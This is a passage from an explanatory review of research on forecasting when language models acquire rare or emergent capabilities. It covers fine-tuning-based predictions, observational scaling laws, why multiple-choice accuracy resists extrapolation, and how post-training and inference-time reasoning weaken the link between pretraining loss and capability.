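Suppose one query in a million leads a model to give dangerous instructions. A test of 10,000 queries would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding such a failure, but 100 million queries from users would produce about 100 of them.

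Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each test query will produce the behavior. Even if no query does so during the test, some will have higher probabilities than others. The researchers use the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen over many more queries.

This method forecasts how a fixed model will behave, not what a larger model will learn. How rare something is in the training data is also largely independent of how rare it is in the model's outputs. A model may have learned an obscure birthplace from a few documents and give it correctly every time someone asks. It may also have learned how to write harmful instructions from thousands of documents but produce them only in response to a very unusual request.

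### Using fine-tuning to find the jump earlier

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used fine-tuning on models that still scored at about chance to try to predict when a capability would appear. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models began to improve on a task at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. The jump therefore occurred in weaker models, and with more fine-tuning examples it occurred in even weaker ones.

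The researchers fine-tuned partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on different numbers of examples. They described each set of scores with the formula:

score = b + g × max(L_jump − L, 0)

Here, L is a model's pretraining loss and b is its score before the jump. The score starts to rise when the loss falls below L_jump, and g sets how quickly it rises. They then fitted a second formula to show how L_jump depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, F:

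L_jump = u + v × (log F)^w

Finally, they predicted when the capability would appear without fine-tuning by setting F to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to find where the jumps occurred. Every prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early they could predict each jump. Their earliest successful predictions used 4.3 times less compute than the jump required for MMLU, 3.9 times less for GSM8K, 2.3 times less for a grammar test and 1.9 times less for a commonsense test.

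An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in compute. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, reducing a compute-optimal model's loss from 2.2 to 2.1 nats takes about 5.5 times as much compute. The OpenLLaMA models were trained on different text, so the figure for them would differ, and many of the actual errors were well below 0.1. But a forecast could be within 0.1 nats and still misjudge the compute needed by a larger factor than the one it extrapolated over.

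The researchers made a more ambitious forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, using Llama 2 models. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. The researchers predicted that the capability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

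Fine-tuning can show whether a small model is able to learn a rare skill at all, because it supplies examples that may be almost absent from the pretraining data. But if the model lacks the skill because its pretraining data contains too few examples, success after fine-tuning does not show that a larger model will learn the skill from the same pretraining data. The method has to rely on the second formula to remove the effect of the added examples.

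The table compares the forecasts so far.

| Forecast | What the researchers extrapolated | Range beyond the fit, in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean log pass rate on code | At least 1,000 times | No figure given |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | Accuracy | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two-step | Loss, then accuracy | Up to 6.7 times | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
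| Hu and colleagues | Success rate from repeated sampling | About 2.6 times | 0.05 percent on code |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which scores start to rise | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Less than 0.1 nats |

### Combining results from public models

Training a new series of models for every forecast is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) instead used about 100 existing public models. A single curve of score against training compute would not fit them all, because models from different developers can have very different abilities after the same amount of compute.

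Ruan and colleagues assume that a small number of underlying abilities account for most differences between models, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A forecaster can estimate the abilities from standard benchmarks and fit a curve relating them to performance on a harder task. Ruan and colleagues report that several capabilities that seemed to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve as these abilities increase, and can be predicted from small models. They also report that simpler benchmarks accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps.

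Other researchers have looked for simpler tasks whose scores correlate with a capability that appears later. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes one such study, which found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than other abilities but still partly predictable.

Both approaches assume that the new capability depends on the same things as performance on the older tests. This is reasonable for a skill that draws on general language ability, but less so for one that depends on a few thousand specialized documents, because two models with the same general ability could have trained on very different numbers of those documents.

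### How many tasks scale predictably?

The successful forecasts might make capabilities look more predictable than they are if researchers mostly report tasks that scale smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues of how test performance relates to pretraining loss, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 percent).

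On some of the other 28 tasks, larger models did worse, or performance rose and fell. On others, scores were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks in one collection that closely followed one type of curve, not a general success rate for forecasts. Some of the sudden rises might fit an S-shaped curve, but that curve would be hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Other collections could contain more or fewer tasks that are too hard for small models.

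Trends also depended on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and a later one and found different trends on three of them. On a commonsense test, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved smoothly in the second, which used a different number of answer options. On a reading test, the second study showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

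The text used to measure loss could even change which training data looked better. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on one web collection appeared to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on general web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

Gadre and colleagues found that error averaged over many tasks was much more predictable than performance on individual tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also describes averages as more predictable. But an average of test scores can hide a rare capability, just as average loss can. If a model's score on one of 46 tasks jumped from zero to 50 percent, the average would rise by only 1.1 points, which is less than the typical error of the direct formula.

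### The problem with wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests present a further difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) used five model families and 12 benchmarks to trace the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score and see where the relation with compute weakens.

The calculation starts with the log-probability the model gives the correct option, then divides that option's probability by the total probability of all the available options. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share of that total.

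Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely several measures of performance on individual questions followed compute. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total probability of all the options, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which had made some jumps in performance disappear in earlier work, did not restore the correlation.

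Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40 percent. It answers correctly if three wrong options have 20 percent each, but incorrectly if one wrong option has all of the remaining 60 percent. A forecast of the correct option's probability alone cannot distinguish these cases.

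A larger model can have a lower loss on a multiple-choice test and still miss a question that a smaller model gets right. For example, a small model might assign a probability of 5 percent to the correct option and 4 percent to its closest competitor, while a larger model assigns them 30 and 35 percent. The larger model gives the correct option six times the probability but ranks the wrong option first.

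The probabilities of correct and wrong options generally rose together as compute increased. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend for every option on every question, but did not test whether such trends extrapolate accurately.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krajewski and colleagues, who found that loss on the correct answer explained more than 95 percent of the variation in accuracy. But Krajewski's group looked at scores for whole benchmarks, while Schaeffer's group looked at individual questions. A forecast for a benchmark can be accurate even if no one can predict which questions the model will answer correctly. Krajewski's models also shared one training recipe and data mixture, which may have made the wrong options change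 more consistently.

### Whether equal loss means equal capability

Several newer studies support a more limited use of loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes or architectures differ. They tested this on a few tasks that very small models can already do to some extent, and found that all the models followed a common trend.

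*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern for models of different sizes trained with several methods of stretching a limited supply of data. It measured the loss on the correct answer for tasks where small models scored close to chance, such as GSM8K and HumanEval, and average accuracy for another five tasks. With both measures, all the models fell on a single curve when plotted against their loss on ordinary text.

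Such a curve would help developers compare two training methods, because the method that reaches a given loss with less compute would also need less compute to reach the corresponding capabilities. But developers could not use the curve to find the loss that a new capability requires. *Small-Scale Experiments* states that changing the data breaks the relation between loss and capabilities, and that small experiments have limited ability to predict capabilities.

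The relation between loss and performance may also fail for very rare skills, even when models are trained on the same data. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, average loss no longer determined performance on an inserted task once the task was as rare as one example per batch. The newer studies probably used much more common tasks, so they do not test the very rare skills that matter most here.

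Results from other fields are less encouraging. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that chemistry models' loss fell with scale, but their performance on practical tasks varied widely. It recommends testing models on a small sample of the target task during training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) has the more modest goal of ranking models instead of predicting their scores. Its method measures how models process expert solutions to a task, without requiring them to produce their own.

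Even forecasts of loss can be inaccurate if researchers do not tune their small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They could not see a clear scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Beyond about a tenfold increase in size, small errors in the estimated loss floor dominated the forecast.

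Small models were more sensitive to these settings than large ones. If a small model lacks a skill because of a poor learning rate, a forecaster might wrongly conclude that the skill requires a larger model.

### What later training changes

All of these methods start from pretraining, but developers usually train a model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This can improve performance on those tasks without making the model better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with very different capabilities.

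Reinforcement learning also changes how often a model uses a skill during training. A skill that helps predict one pretraining token in a billion might be necessary for every task in a later reinforcement learning run. The skill's frequency in the pretraining data would then be a poor guide to when the finished model would have it.

A small difference in success rate after pretraining could also become a large one after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. If its success rate is one in 100,000, it has only a 0.06 percent chance of solving a problem at least once, so there is rarely a correct solution to reinforce. If its success rate is one in 100, the chance is 47 percent. Models with either success rate would score close to zero on an ordinary test, but measurements of rare successes, like those from PassUntil, might help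 predict which models would benefit from the training.

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as several hundred examples was often enough to make a capability appear in a weaker model. A forecast of how large a model must be to solve a task from a prompt alone may therefore overestimate the size needed after fine-tuning. Krajewski and colleagues note that their formulas describe only pretraining and might need more terms to cover later stages of training.

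Some later training has smaller effects. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Training on problems with checkable answers has a different purpose, so this result does not show that its effects are also small.

Reasoning at inference, when a model works through a problem before answering, also weakens the link. The model's parameters and pretraining loss stay the same, but its score changes with the amount of computation it uses to answer, as in Li's tests of factual knowledge.

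The simplest way to use more computation is to make several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63 percent of the time. Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts to their formula for code problems and predicted results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 2.8 points. But this measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Practical use also requires identifying the correct attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests but much harder for an essay. A long chain of reasoning also differs from independent attempts because the model can build on its earlier steps.

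### Trends across finished models

Some forecasters avoid these problems by extrapolating the performance of finished models, which already includes the effects of later training. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

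Forecasters can plot these measures against release dates and extend the trend. This does not require a link between pretraining loss and test scores, but it assumes that more compute, better data and new training methods will together keep improving models at a similar pace. The trend does not show when a model will acquire a particular rare skill, because two models with the same index or time horizon can succeed on different tasks.
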